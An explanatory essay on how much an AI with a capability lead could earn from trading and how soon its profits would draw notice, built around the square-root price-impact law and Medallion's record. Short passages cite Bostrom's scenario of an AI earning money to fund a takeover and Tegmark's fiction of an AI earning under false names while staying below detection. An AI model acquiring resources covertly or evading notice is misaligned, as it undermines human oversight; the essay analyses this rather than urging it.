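# How much an AI could earn by trading, and how soon it would be noticed

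## Where do trading profits come from, and why would an AI seek them?

In financial markets, people, companies and governments buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies, and contracts whose value depends on these. Most of this trading is electronic, and a trader needs little more than an account, a connection and some starting money. Writers on artificial intelligence have therefore supposed that a sufficiently advanced AI, or whoever controlled one, could raise money by trading. If someone had an AI lead, meaning AI clearly more capable than anyone else's, how much could they make from trading, and how soon would others realize from the profits that something odd was going on? To answer that, it helps to know what happens when somebody buys a share, and whose money a successful trader ends up with.

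### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a company's shares trade at about $50. The exchange keeps an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a number of shares. At some moment the highest offer to buy is $50.00 and the lowest offer to sell is $50.02. The 2-cent gap is the spread. Sellers are offering 300 shares at $50.02, another 500 at $50.03 and 1,000 more at $50.05.

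Suppose a fund wants to buy 1,000 shares immediately. It buys the 300 offered at $50.02, the 500 at $50.03, and 200 of those at $50.05, for a total of $50,031. At $50.01, halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell, the same shares would have cost $50,010, so buying immediately cost the fund an extra $21. The next buyer must now pay at least $50.05 a share until somebody posts a lower offer. The price change caused by a trader's own buying or selling is called market impact.

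The seller of the first 300 shares was quite likely a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell and earns the spread between the two prices. It hopes to buy 300 shares back from somebody else at $50.00 and keep 2 cents on each, or $6. But it doesn't know why the fund is buying. If the fund has worked out that the company is about to announce strong results, the price may go to $55, and the market maker will have sold its shares for about $1,500 too little. That loss would cancel the earnings from about 250 ordinary trades of the same size. Market makers therefore widen their spreads when they suspect an informed trader, one who knows something about future prices that the market does not. A trader who is nearly always right can expect worse prices once its counterparties notice.

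Whether 1,000 shares is a large order depends on trading volume, the number of shares traded in a day. If that is 2 million, the fund's order is 0.05% of it and hardly anyone will care. Another useful measure is volatility, the typical size of a price's random moves over a stated period. If it is 2% a day, that is $1 on this share, nearly fifty times what the fund paid per share to trade quickly. Random moves partly cancel out, so volatility grows only with the square root of time. Daily volatility of 2% therefore becomes about 32% over a year of roughly 252 trading days.

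The fund may have paid mostly with borrowed money. Trading this way, called leverage, makes gains and losses larger relative to the fund's own capital. With $10,000 of its own and $40,000 of debt, a fund makes 10% on its capital when the share rises 2%, before interest, and loses everything when the share falls 20%. The usual lender to a hedge fund (a private investment pool for institutions and the wealthy) is a prime broker, a bank that also holds the fund's securities and therefore sees its positions. If prices fall, the prime broker can demand more collateral or sell the holdings, so a fund can be right about a share and still go broke before the price rises.

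Borrowing also makes a raw return a poor measure of skill, since anyone can roughly double a return by borrowing to double the stake. Investors often use the Sharpe ratio instead, which is the yearly return above the risk-free rate (roughly what short-term government debt pays) divided by yearly volatility. A fund that returns 12% when government debt pays 4%, with a volatility of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Borrowing multiplies the excess return and the volatility by about the same factor, so the ratio stays about the same.

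The Sharpe ratio also determines how long it takes to distinguish skill from luck. Over *T* years, the expected gain grows with *T* and the random part only with √*T*, so a trader with Sharpe ratio *S* can expect a record *S*√*T* standard deviations above what luck alone would give. Reaching two standard deviations, a common threshold, takes 4/*S*² years, or sixteen years at a ratio of 0.5, one year at 2, and three months at 4. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) gives the same inverse-square rule for estimating an expected return, and puts the wait at decades in many cases. A trader with a very large advantage would quickly find out that it had one. So would anyone else who could see its daily results, such as a prime broker, which can see many of them.

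### Who pays the trader

A profit alone doesn't show where the money came from. Some of it is payment for bearing risk. Shares can lose half their value, so most people hold them only if they expect to earn more than government debt would pay. The companies that issue shares provide this extra return, because they raise less money than they would if investors didn't mind the risk. Wheat farmers pay in the same way when they sell next summer's harvest today at a slightly low price to avoid the risk. Anyone can collect this kind of payment without skill by buying an index fund, which holds the whole market.

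The market maker's 2 cents are a fee that people in a hurry pay for being able to trade at once. Better forecasting helps a market maker avoid customers who know more than it does, but speed and capital also matter a great deal. Noguer i Alonso points out that some short-lived price patterns stay predictable because only the fastest or best-funded traders can profit from them.

An edge, which finance calls alpha, is the return a trader can expect beyond payment for risk, before the cost of its own trading. This money comes from other traders. If a fund buys at $50 because it correctly foresees a rise to $55, the seller gives up $5 a share. Economists usually explain why people keep selling to better-informed traders by pointing to noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to information about the price. For example, someone may sell shares to pay for a house, or an index fund may buy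 a share because the index now includes it. These traders may be perfectly sensible, but they still lose on average to informed traders. They are also partly a theoretical device. Dow and Gorton (2006), in *Noise Traders*, introduce them as agents whose existence economists have hypothesized, so no record shows how much they lose each year.

Telling these kinds of profit apart takes some care. Suppose a fund returns 15% in a year when the whole market returns 12%. A fund could have made 14% just by borrowing an extra 25% of its own money at 4% and investing everything in the market. That leaves at most one point for service or edge, and one year of returns is too little to distinguish that point from luck.

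Nor does an edge turn into profit automatically. Noguer i Alonso writes what a trader can expect to keep as

net gain = expected gain above the risk-free return − trading costs − market impact − cost of capital

where the cost of capital includes what borrowing and risk limits take away. A pattern in prices can be perfectly real and still pay nothing, because it is too small or too expensive to trade. Competition, on this account, pushes the net figure down to zero or below for the marginal trader, the last one for whom joining in might have been worthwhile. The figure can remain positive for someone with lower costs or better information.

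### Why prices leave something to find

Competition can't remove every trading edge, because research costs money. If prices already reflected everything research could uncover, nobody would earn anything by doing it, so nobody would do it, and prices couldn't reflect what it would have uncovered. The economists Grossman and Stiglitz built a model around this puzzle in their 1980 paper *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*.

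Their market has a safe asset with a fixed return and a risky one that pays

*u* = θ + ε

A trader can pay a cost *c* to learn θ in advance, but nobody can learn ε. Traders who don't pay see only the price. They know that a high price often means that informed traders have seen a high θ and bought. But the supply of the risky asset also varies at random, and uninformed traders can't observe it, so a high price may just mean that supply is short. Without this random supply, which is the noise in the model, the price would reveal θ completely.

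When few people pay for research, those few buy cheaply and sell dearly at the expense of the rest. As more people pay, the price carries more of θ, which hands part of the information to traders who spent nothing. The gains also have to go round more researchers. People keep switching sides until the two groups do equally well, counting the cost of the research. Where some traders pay and some don't, the balance comes out as

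Var(*u* | price) / Var(*u* | θ) = e^(2*ac*)

with *a* standing for how strongly traders dislike risk. The left side compares two uncertainties about the asset's payoff, that of someone who sees only the price and that of someone who has paid. If *ac* is 0.05, the ratio is about 1.105, so a trader who relies on the price faces roughly 10% more variance than one who did the research. The researchers' reward comes out of that gap. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Adding noise, oddly enough, doesn't make prices less informative in the end. It attracts additional informed traders, just enough of them to offset it.

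In this model, better AI could either make research cheaper for everyone or give one trader an advantage. If research gets cheaper for everyone, *c* falls, prices become more informative and the gap narrows. Everyone in the model can buy the same information at the same cost, so in equilibrium researchers do no better than traders who skip the research. A trader who could learn θ for a small fraction of *c*, or forecast part of what everyone else has to treat as ε, would do better than both groups. The model gives little help in estimating how much better, because it assumes each trader is too small to move the price, and a trader trying to get very rich would trade enough to move it.

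Noguer i Alonso argues that ε contains much that a better mind could in principle forecast, because price moves have causes, and a market can be efficient relative to public daily data without being efficient relative to what a superior model infers. Noguer i Alonso also cautions that some causes are hidden or expensive to observe, useful signals are weak relative to the noise, and relationships between variables can change before anyone has enough data to learn them. Extra intelligence helps with some of these problems, but it can't produce decades of data about a relationship that appeared last year.

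### The idea that an AI could fund itself

The scientists Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in The Independent in May 2014 that one could imagine machines with superhuman intelligence "outsmarting financial markets". They listed this first, ahead of out-inventing human researchers, but mentioned it only in passing and did not explain how the machines would do it.

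The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, treats money as something an AI could use to take over. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* goes through the abilities he thinks could make a takeover possible. They include hacking, which would let the AI, among other things, steal money, and economic productivity, which would let it earn money to spend on the takeover. Trading would be an obvious way to earn it, though far from the only one. Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, so the scenario is a weak guide to what an AI with a more modest lead would earn.

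*The Awakening Marketplace*, an undated essay, describes the stock market as a network of human and machine agents that decide where money should go. The machines' share of these decisions grows until one huge distributed AI makes most of them. In this account, the AI grows out of trading itself, rather than using trading to fund some other project.

In VentureBeat, Alston Ghafourifar, who runs an AI company, described how AI might come to predict almost any price. One system would predict interest rates perfectly, another inflation, and a third the earnings of some industry. Enough of these systems combined could predict almost any price, and a single investor would then be given the result. Ghafourifar concedes that this was far beyond the technology of the day. He also assumes that near-perfect predictors of such things can exist, which is the hard part. People arguing about AI online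 have suggested daily returns even without perfect prediction, and one figure that has persisted is 2%.

Trading could appeal to an AI because it needs no factory, few staff and no customers to win over, and both orders and profits travel as electronic messages. A trader can start with a small account and reinvest its profits, and prime brokers will lend to one with a good record. Secrecy may matter more than any of these advantages, because a trader reveals only its orders, while a company selling an astonishing product has to show it to people.

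One objection is that a very capable AI would have more profitable things to do than trade. In Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), whose opening Nautilus published as *The Last Invention of Man*, a secretive team with a rapidly improving AI first considers making a fortune on the stock market. It drops the idea partly because new rules on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price) have narrowed its options, but mostly because it concludes that it would earn far less from trading than from selling its own products, even though it would beat other investors. It goes into animated entertainment instead and is taking in more than $100 million a day after three months. The figures are fictional and so aren't evidence, but it is fair to compare trading with other ways of making money. The comparison matters less if the AI's advantage lies mainly in forecasting, or if whoever controls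 the AI needs to keep its products hidden.

Another objection is that no advantage lasts. Ben Carlson, an author quoted in VentureBeat, expects other funds to copy any strategy that works, and more money to follow until the profit is gone. This describes ordinary strategies well. An AI lead, by definition, can't be copied at once, so the objection depends on how long the lead lasts. But rivals can reduce the AI's profits without copying it, because they can learn from the prices its trades have moved, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

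The economist Robert Shiller doubts that a "financial singularity", in which computers set every price correctly, will ever arrive, because an AI would have to account for the irrational people in markets. This seems right to me as an argument against perfect prices.

*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "As an argument against perfect prices this is reasonable."*

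It is much weaker against a single trader with an advantage, because an informed trader profits from people who trade for poor reasons.

The supply of mispriced shares may also limit an AI's profits. At any moment only so many shares are on sale at the wrong price, and buying them pushes the price toward the right one. The AI could then move on to another mispriced company, with as many copies of itself searching as its computers can run. How much this would earn depends on how many separate mispricings there are and how much the AI can invest in each before the price corrects.

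Two limits therefore restrict how much a trader can earn from good forecasts. The first is that the trader's own orders move prices against it, and the impact grows roughly with the square root of an order's share of daily volume, so every strategy has a capacity, an amount of money at which its total profit stops growing. The second is exposure, because large profits leave traces with brokers, rivals, tax authorities, courts and regulators. Tegmark's fictional team runs into both limits before it considers shares. It first earns money by having the AI do small paid tasks on an online marketplace under false names, and the money doubles every eight hours until the supply of tasks starts to run out. By then, the team can't earn more than about $1 million a day without drawing attention.

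## How does a trader's own size use up its profit?

A fund can usually buy 1,000 shares at once from whatever sellers are offering, but the order book holds far too few to fill a purchase of 200,000. The shares available at the best price typically come to about a thousandth of a day's trading, according to *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues, 2011). Large traders therefore split an order into many small ones and place them over hours. Each small purchase raises the price slightly, so the later ones cost more. From here on, "order" means the whole purchase or sale, including all its pieces.

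### The square-root law

Researchers have measured how far prices move during such orders, and most of them summarize the result as

impact = *Y* × σ × √(*Q*/*V*)

Here *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the total volume traded in a day, and σ is daily volatility. *Q* and *V* are either both in shares or both in dollars. Impact is the average price change between the start and the end of the order, as a fraction of the price. *Y* is a number estimated from data, and it is usually near 1.

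The $50 share in the earlier example has a daily volume of 2 million shares and a volatility of 2%. If *Y* is 1, an order for 1% of the day's volume (20,000 shares, or $1 million) raises its price by 0.2%, or 10 cents. An order for 10% ($10 million) raises it by 0.63%, or about 32 cents, so an order ten times as large has only about three times the impact.

The square-root rule is better understood as making small orders surprisingly expensive than as making large orders cheap. If buying a whole day's volume moves the price by one day's volatility, 2% here, then an order for 1% of volume would move it by 0.02% if impact were proportional to size, but by 0.2% under the square-root rule. Kyle's model, the best-known theory of informed trading, has impact growing in proportion to size, so it doesn't reproduce the square-root rule.

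The price also climbs along the same square-root curve while the order is under way, steeply at first and then more gently. The trader's average extra cost is therefore

(1/*Q*) ∫₀^*Q* *Y*σ√(*q*/*V*) d*q* = (2/3) × *Y*σ√(*Q*/*V*)

or two thirds of the final impact. For the $1 million order, this comes to 0.13%, or about $1,333.

Trading more slowly doesn't seem to reduce the impact much. Suppose two traders place orders of the same size. One accounts for 1% of the trading while its order runs, and the other spreads its order out until it accounts for only 0.1%. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, describe the impact as essentially the same in both cases, and call this the counterintuitive part of the law.

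All of this describes average impact. On a share that moves about 2% on an ordinary day, nobody can distinguish a 0.2% impact from one order from the share's usual movement. If the order takes the whole day, a researcher needs about 400 similar orders for the average impact to be two standard errors from zero. Studies of impact therefore need very large collections of orders, most of which belong to banks, funds and exchanges that don't share them.

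### How well does it fit?

The most complete test is Sato and Kanazawa's (2024) *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which uses Tokyo exchange records showing which trading desk placed every order in every liquid share from January 2012 to November 2019. They counted an unbroken run of purchases (or sales) by one desk as a single order and estimated the exponent, which the law puts at one half, separately for each share. Across 2,299 samples, it averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. They then simulated prices with an exponent of exactly one half and measured them in the same way. The simulated exponents had the same average and a standard deviation of 0.062, so the differences between shares are mostly measurement noise. Estimates for 1,293 individual traders averaged 0.493, with considerably more scatter.

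The main dissent from the square-root law comes from an older paper, *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact* (Almgren, Thum and colleagues, 2005). It started with almost 700,000 orders that Citigroup had executed in US shares and kept 29,509 after dropping small, unusual or badly timed ones. The paper splits impact into a permanent part, still there half an hour after the order ended, and a temporary part that depends on how fast the trader buys. For the temporary part it found an exponent of 0.600, give or take 0.038, and rejected one half. The square-root law relates total impact to size, so its exponent doesn't measure quite the same thing. But the two do disagree about whether speed matters. In the paper's model, buying 10% of a day's volume in IBM costs 0.32% if the trader does it in a tenth of a day and 0.18% over half a day. The square-root law with *Y* at 1 gives 0.33% either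 way. The two approaches differ by less than a factor of two here, which is close enough for estimating how much money a trader could make.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from one Paris hedge fund company, Capital Fund Management (CFM). Tóth and colleagues used nearly 500,000 of its futures trades from 2007 to 2010 and found exponents of 0.5 or 0.6, depending on how coarse the contract's price steps were. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) found an exponent of 0.48 from about 190,000 CFM futures orders between 2012 and 2022. These records are good because a firm knows exactly which of its own trades belonged together, but outsiders can't check them, and CFM researchers also wrote several of the theoretical papers on the subject.

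Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tried to test the law without private records. He used the public feed of Apple's trades on Nasdaq and treated each stretch of a minute or more in which buying or selling clearly dominated as one order. His 1,012 reconstructed orders gave an exponent of 0.50, with a 95% range of 0.32 to 0.66, which rules out impact proportional to size but not much else. Reconstructed orders are also open to doubt because the law still holds when researchers randomly shuffle the traders' identities, which produces "orders" that no real trader placed. Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025), who discuss this finding in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II*, suggest that shuffling may preserve something relevant, such as how often different traders trade, and their simulations support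 the use of well-chosen reconstructions. Still, reconstructed orders can fit the law without telling us much about what any real trader paid.

The value of *Y* is much less certain than the exponent. Sato and Kanazawa's average was 0.84 across shares and 1.5 across traders. Vasaikar found 0.69 for Apple, or 0.34 after halving to correct for other people's trades that his method had included. Bouchaud and colleagues give 0.5 as the commonly reported value. These differences matter a lot because the most a trader can earn depends on the square of *Y*.

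The evidence for the law also covers a limited range of order sizes. CFM's orders ran from 0.01% to 10% of a day's volume, with an average around 0.1%, and none lasted longer than a day. In the Citigroup sample, three quarters of the orders were under 1.4% of daily volume, and Almgren and colleagues say that orders above a few percent involve uncertainties their model leaves out. A trader buying several days' worth of volume would therefore be relying on extrapolation. Sato and Kanazawa expect the impact of sufficiently small orders to be proportional to their size, which would make them cheaper than the square-root law implies.

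### Why a square root?

Nobody has settled this. It matters here because the explanations differ on whether a cleverer trader could avoid the cost.

Tóth and colleagues consider the orders people would be willing to place but haven't shown. On a typical day, investors trade about a thousandth of a company's market value, while the order book at any instant holds about a hundred-thousandth, so most of the willingness to trade stays hidden. As the price moves, it uses up the hidden orders closest to it, so the number of willing sellers is close to zero at the current price and grows roughly in proportion to the distance above it. If there are *bu* shares for sale at a distance *u*, buying everything up to a distance Δ takes *b*Δ²/2 shares. The price change therefore grows with the square root of the number of shares bought.

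However, a later version of this model produces the law only when the trader makes up a large part of the volume, and the measurements come from traders who make up a small part. In the model, a small trader's impact is inversely proportional to the square root of the time the order takes, so an order spread over ten times as long would have about a third of the impact. Bouchaud and colleagues point out that an effect this large would be impossible to miss in the data, and it isn't there.

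Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, derives the law from the near-randomness of prices. Other traders quickly remove any simple pattern, so the price should look like a random walk whether or not a particular trader is active. That trader's own contribution must then also build up like a random walk, whose typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Bouchaud and colleagues object that this gives the typical size of a fluctuation, while the law describes the average push in the direction of the order. For the argument to explain an average push, other traders would have to notice that an order had started, which is hard because trades are anonymous. They estimate that detecting an order from the pattern of buying and selling alone would take about a hundred trades in a favorable case, where the order is 10% of the volume, and about a million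 in an unfavorable one, where it is 1%. They concede that trade sizes, timing and the habits of particular brokers could reveal an order sooner.

They prefer an argument about volume. Suppose *M* orders of equal size make up a day's trading, each buying or selling at random, and each moves the price by *Y*σ(1/*M*)^δ. Adding up the variances gives

*M* × *Y*²σ² × *M*^(−2δ) = *Y*²σ² × *M*^(1−2δ)

If orders are to explain the same fraction of a stock's daily variance whether there are ten of them or a thousand, *M* has to drop out, which requires δ = 1/2. This argument does not yet explain why the fraction should stay the same. Two older theories have done worse. They tied the exponent to the mix of large and small orders in each stock, but Sato and Kanazawa found no such relationship in Tokyo. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026)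 switches off parts of a simulated market to look for the cause, and points to the two mechanisms in its title.

An AI that was very good at hiding its orders might trade far more cheaply than anyone does now if impact arises because other traders detect an order, but hiding wouldn't help much if impact arises because every buyer needs a seller and more sellers turn up only at higher prices. The evidence somewhat favors the second explanation. Traders with very different strategies and habits show the same square-root law, and CFM's isolated orders, which ought to be hard to detect, seem to follow it too. Sato and Kanazawa list what determines *Y* as an open question, so a superior trader might manage a lower *Y* than others, but the law would keep its shape.

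### The most profitable size

Suppose a trader correctly expects a share to rise by a fraction α. This is its edge. Buying an amount *Q* earns α*Q* before trading costs, and the average impact cost takes away part of that:

profit = α*Q* − (2/3) × *Y*σ × *Q*^1.5 / *V*^0.5

The first term grows in proportion to *Q* and the second grows faster, so the profit rises, levels off and then falls. It peaks where its slope is zero, α = *Y*σ√(*Q*/*V*), which is the point where the trader has pushed the price up by the whole edge and the next share is no longer worth buying. Solving for *Q* gives

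best *Q* = *V* × (α/*Y*σ)²

At this size two thirds of the edge has gone on impact, and the remaining third is the profit:

maximum profit = α × best *Q* / 3 = *V*α³ / (3*Y*²σ²)

For the $50 share, with $100 million of daily volume and an edge of 0.2%, the most profitable trade is $1 million. At that size the forecast is worth $2,000 and impact costs $1,333, so the trader keeps $667. A trade half as large would earn $529, and one twice as large would earn only $229. At 2.25 times the best size the profit is zero, and any larger trade loses money even if the forecast is right.

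So trading too much is a worse mistake than trading too little. Hey and colleagues find the same in a more elaborate model, where impact fades after each trade. A trader who wrongly assumes that impact is proportional to size trades too cautiously and gives up some profit, but one who assumes that the impact curve flattens more than it does can lose money even with a good forecast. In their model, a trader with a lasting forecast and square-root impact does best by giving up two thirds of the edge to impact, compared with half if impact is proportional to size.

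The best size is the strategy's capacity. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (Kakushadze, 2014) describes capacity as how much capital a trading signal can absorb on its own, and notes that calculating it requires a model of impact. Limited capacity explains why a fund with an excellent record may turn investors away, as Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund does.

Capacity grows with the square of the edge, and maximum profit with its cube. A trader whose edge is 26% larger than a rival's can earn twice as much, and one with double the edge can earn eight times as much. A trader with slightly better forecasts than everyone else might therefore earn much more, but a small overestimate of the edge also produces a large overestimate of the profit.

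### What an edge would earn in US shares

The formula also works for a whole market. If every share has the same volatility and the trader has the same edge in each, the best orders and the profits add up across shares, and *V* becomes the market's total volume.

For US shares, that total averaged $1.1 trillion a day in 2025, with a peak of $1.86 trillion on April 9, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review*. MEMX's *Another Equity Volume Record; New Zero-Day Options Drive Growth* (2026) gives the same average for February 2026 but calls it a record, after $1.0 trillion in January, so the two exchange operators evidently count somewhat differently. Volume also varies from month to month. The number of shares traded fell by a quarter between June and July 2026, according to Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), but by the end of November Basar (2026), in *U.S. Exchanges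 Handle Record Volumes*, was reporting records again. The table uses $1.1 trillion, a volatility of 2% a day, *Y* = 1 and 252 trading days a year.

| Edge per trade | How often the forecast gets the direction right | Best total order per day | Profit per day | Profit per year | Profit per year if leaving costs as much as entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 52% | $2.8 billion (0.25% of volume) | $0.9 million | $0.23 billion | $0.06 billion |
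| 0.2% | 54% | $11 billion (1%) | $7.3 million | $1.8 billion | $0.46 billion |
| 0.5% | 60% | $69 billion (6.25%) | $115 million | $29 billion | $7.2 billion |

At a round $1 trillion a day, the yearly profits would be about $0.2, $1.7 and $26 billion. The second column shows what each edge would mean for a trader who makes a one-day forecast for every share, if daily price moves follow a bell curve. Being right 60% of the time is harder than it sounds, because the trader has to do it on thousands of shares every day, after everyone else has already traded on what they know.

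The last column includes the impact of selling, because a trader who buys usually has to sell later. If selling has the same impact as buying, the cost per dollar doubles, and the most profitable order size and its profit both fall to a quarter. Shares have to be sold, but some positions don't, because options expire and bonds get repaid.

On the other hand, if *Y* is 0.5, the profits are four times as large, which exactly cancels the cost of getting out. Across the full range of estimates for *Y*, from 0.34 to 1.5, profit varies by a factor of nearly twenty. Profit depends on volatility in the same way, so an edge of the same size earns four times as much on shares that move 1% a day as on shares that move 2%, although smaller moves presumably also leave less to forecast.

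Most of the other assumptions make the profits in the table too high. The table assumes that the trader finds a new edge of the same size in every share every day, and that the impact of each day's trades is gone by the next morning. Impact actually takes longer to fade, so a trader who buys the same share several days running pays again for some of its earlier purchases. The table also leaves out the effect of trading one share on the prices of others, although buying one oil company probably moves the prices of other oil companies a little. Almgren and colleagues leave this effect out too, because their data couldn't show it. The table also excludes fees, interest and the spread. On the $50 share, half the spread is 0.02%, which is more than half of what the trader keeps from a 0.1% edge (a third of it, or about 0.033%). Finally, the formula doesn't limit how much risk the trader takes,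 whereas Noguer i Alonso subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the position.

The capital a trader needs also depends on how long each forecast takes to come true. The profit formula gives the same profit whether the 0.5% arrives tomorrow or next month. But a trader who buys or sells $69 billion of shares every day and waits 21 trading days for each forecast to come true ends up holding positions worth $1.4 trillion. Forecasts that come true quickly are therefore much more useful to a trader who starts with little capital.

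Capacity also invalidates the arithmetic behind the most exciting claims about AI traders. At 2% a day, $1 million grows to $147 million in a year and to about $22 billion in two. Earning another 2% the next day would require a profit of more than $430 million, nearly four times the best daily profit in the table. Returns can compound while the account is small, but once it reaches capacity, additional money earns nothing extra, and wealth grows by a roughly fixed amount each day instead of a fixed percentage.

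A recent AI strategy gives an idea of the size at which this might begin to matter. *Alpha-R1* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) trained a small language model to read market news and recent prices and choose among 40 preselected trading signals, with the resulting portfolio's returns as its main reward. In a 12-month simulation on the large US companies in the S&P 500 index, the strategy returned 47.87% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.62. If it replaced all its shares every five trading days, the paper's example holding period, it made about 0.78% per round. Suppose, generously, that all of this was edge and none came from the market's general rise. With *Y* at 1, volatility at 2% and impact on both buying and selling, the most profitable order under the formula is 3.8% of a share's daily volume. For a company whose shares trade $500 million a day, that is $19 million. A portfolio of ten such companies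 would reach capacity at under $200 million, where its return would have fallen from 48% a year to about 14%. Subtracting the market's rise from the edge would lower that capacity.

### When others find the same edge

So far, we have assumed that only one trader has the forecast. If other traders make the same forecast, they buy the same shares at the same time and push the price up for one another, which is called crowding.

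The square-root law gives a rough estimate of how much traders lose by sharing an edge. Suppose several traders share one, trade over the same hours and each choose the most profitable size for themselves, given what the others do. Two traders will together buy 1.44 times what one would have bought alone, and each will earn 43% of what it could have made without the other. With ten traders, the total rises to about twice the single trader's best size, and impact uses up 95% of the edge. All ten together earn 29% of what one would have made alone, or about 3% each. They trade too much in total because each trader bears only part of the impact it causes.

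So a firm's lead over its rivals matters more than how intelligent its AI is. If ten firms have equally capable AIs that reach the same conclusions, they don't earn much. A firm whose forecasts differ from everyone else's may earn more, even with a smaller edge, because nobody is competing to buy the same shares.

Crowding is one way an edge decays. When traders buy ahead of an expected rise, they make some of the rise happen early, so the pattern is weaker in later data. Noguer i Alonso calls this kind of difficulty endogenous, meaning that traders produce it themselves by using what they know. It affects even a trader with no imitators, because its own purchases move the price toward its forecast.

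A single forecast can also lose its value within days or even hours. Hey and colleagues found that the impact of CFM's futures orders faded over about a fifth of a day, though their data allowed only a rough estimate. In their model, a trader should trade four times as fast on a forecast that loses its value at that rate as on one that lasts, because waiting would cost more than the extra impact.

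### An edge that died of something else

Strategies can stop working for reasons other than size, and fast trend-following is a good example. Trend-followers buy what has recently risen and sell what has recently fallen, mostly in futures, and this was profitable for a long time. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (Kurth, Eisler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 100 futures contracts. The fastest version's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.84 in 1995–2009 to 0.12 in 2009–2025, and the slowest version's fell from 0.70 to 0.40. Each ratio has an error of about 0.25, so the fastest version's drop is roughly twice its standard error, while the slowest version's could be chance.

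Too much money chasing trends doesn't explain why the funds' profits collapsed, because the dates don't fit and the estimated effect is too small. The funds' assets leveled off around 2012 and peaked in 2022, years after the profits had gone. Trading in futures grew sharply from 2018, which should have given the funds more room, but the profits didn't come back. Kurth and colleagues used the square-root law to estimate how much the industry's own price impact hurt its returns. Assuming that the industry made up 1% of the volume, they found that impact lowered its Sharpe ratio by about 0.1, and even three times that wouldn't explain the collapse.

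In the most convincing check, the researchers recalculated the strategy's returns as if it could trade at no cost, at the closing price on the day the signal appeared. Returns after 2008 were still flat. If price impact had been using up a healthy profit, that profit should have reappeared. The researchers allow that limited capacity may have hurt funds in a smaller way, by keeping them out of less heavily traded markets.

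Kurth and colleagues argue that trend-followers' original profit came partly from their own price impact. When trend-followers buy, they push the price up, which strengthens the trend and brings in more trend-followers. After the financial crisis, most market making was taken over by high-frequency firms, which pull back when they see predictable buying coming. In Kurth and colleagues' account, this made it too expensive for trend-followers to keep pushing prices along in contracts with very small price steps, where the order book is thin. The evidence for this last claim is that trend-following stopped making money in those contracts at every speed, but has stayed about as profitable as before in contracts with larger steps.

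## What do the most profitable trading firms show?

If price impact limits what a strategy can earn, even the traders with the best forecasts should at some point stop growing. The best-known test case is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm that the mathematician Jim Simons founded in 1982. *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds* (Oster and Burton, 2024), an obituary of Simons, reports that many people in finance think no one has ever built a better machine for making money. A few other firms now take in more each year, using different methods.

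### Medallion's record

Medallion started in 1988 and nearly failed. By April 1989 it was about 30% below its peak, according to Teitelbaum's 2007 profile, *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets*. Simons overruled a partner who wanted to keep trading, and a small group spent six months rebuilding the system. The new version made only short-term trades and returned about 56% after fees in 1990.

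From 1988 to 2018, the fund's returns averaged 66% a year before fees, with no losing years on that measure. These figures come from *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 biography of Simons. *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) describes a short paper in which Bradford Cornell, a finance professor, analyzed these returns. Cornell calculated that $100 invested at the start would have grown to almost $399 million by the end of 2018, with no fees and all profits reinvested. That is a compound return of 63% a year, which is lower than the 66% simple average because returns varied from year to year. The same $100 in the US stock market would have grown to $1,910.

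Cornell also imagined an investor who knew in advance whether shares or government debt would do better each month, and always held the better one. That investor would have ended up with $331,288, less than a thousandth of the Medallion figure. Perfect foresight about one thing, used twelve times a year without borrowing, earned much less than a slight advantage used on thousands of positions at a time with borrowed money. This is evidence against the idea that an AI would get rich by predicting crashes.

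Renaissance has given the government similar numbers. It needed the Labor Department's permission to let employees put their retirement savings into Medallion, so it had to describe the fund. The Department of Labor's *Proposed Exemptions From Certain Prohibited Transaction Restrictions* (2012) gives an average of 76.91% a year before fees over twenty years. A second application, printed in the Federal Register (2014), gives 71.88% for 1994 to 2013. Both periods leave out the fund's weak first two years, which probably explains why the averages are higher than Zuckerman's. The department repeated Renaissance's statements without vouching for them, but an outside accounting firm audits the fund every year, and Renaissance would have had little reason to risk lying for the sake of a retirement plan.

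Renaissance charges Medallion's investors 5% of the fund's assets each year and up to 44% of the profits, which brought the average return down to about 39%. The return before fees is the right measure of how much a trader can take out of markets. Almost all of the fund's investors are Renaissance's own owners and employees, so the fees mostly move money among them.

Bloomberg's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box*, from 2016, put Medallion's total profit at about $55 billion over 28 years, while Zuckerman's book puts it at more than $100 billion by 2018. The gap would be roughly explained if Bloomberg counted profit after fees and Zuckerman counted it before fees.

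### Why the fund stays near $10 billion

Renaissance stopped accepting new money from outsiders in 1993 and removed the last of them from Medallion in 2005. Simons had decided almost from the beginning that too much money would ruin the returns. Medallion held about $6 billion in mid-2007, $10.2 billion in April 2011 and $10.3 billion in March 2013. Bloomberg reported that by 2016 the firm was capping the fund at between $9 billion and $10 billion and paying out profits every six months. The most recent figures, which Hedgeweek took from a post by Zuckerman, are a fund size of about $12 billion and a return of 30% in 2024.

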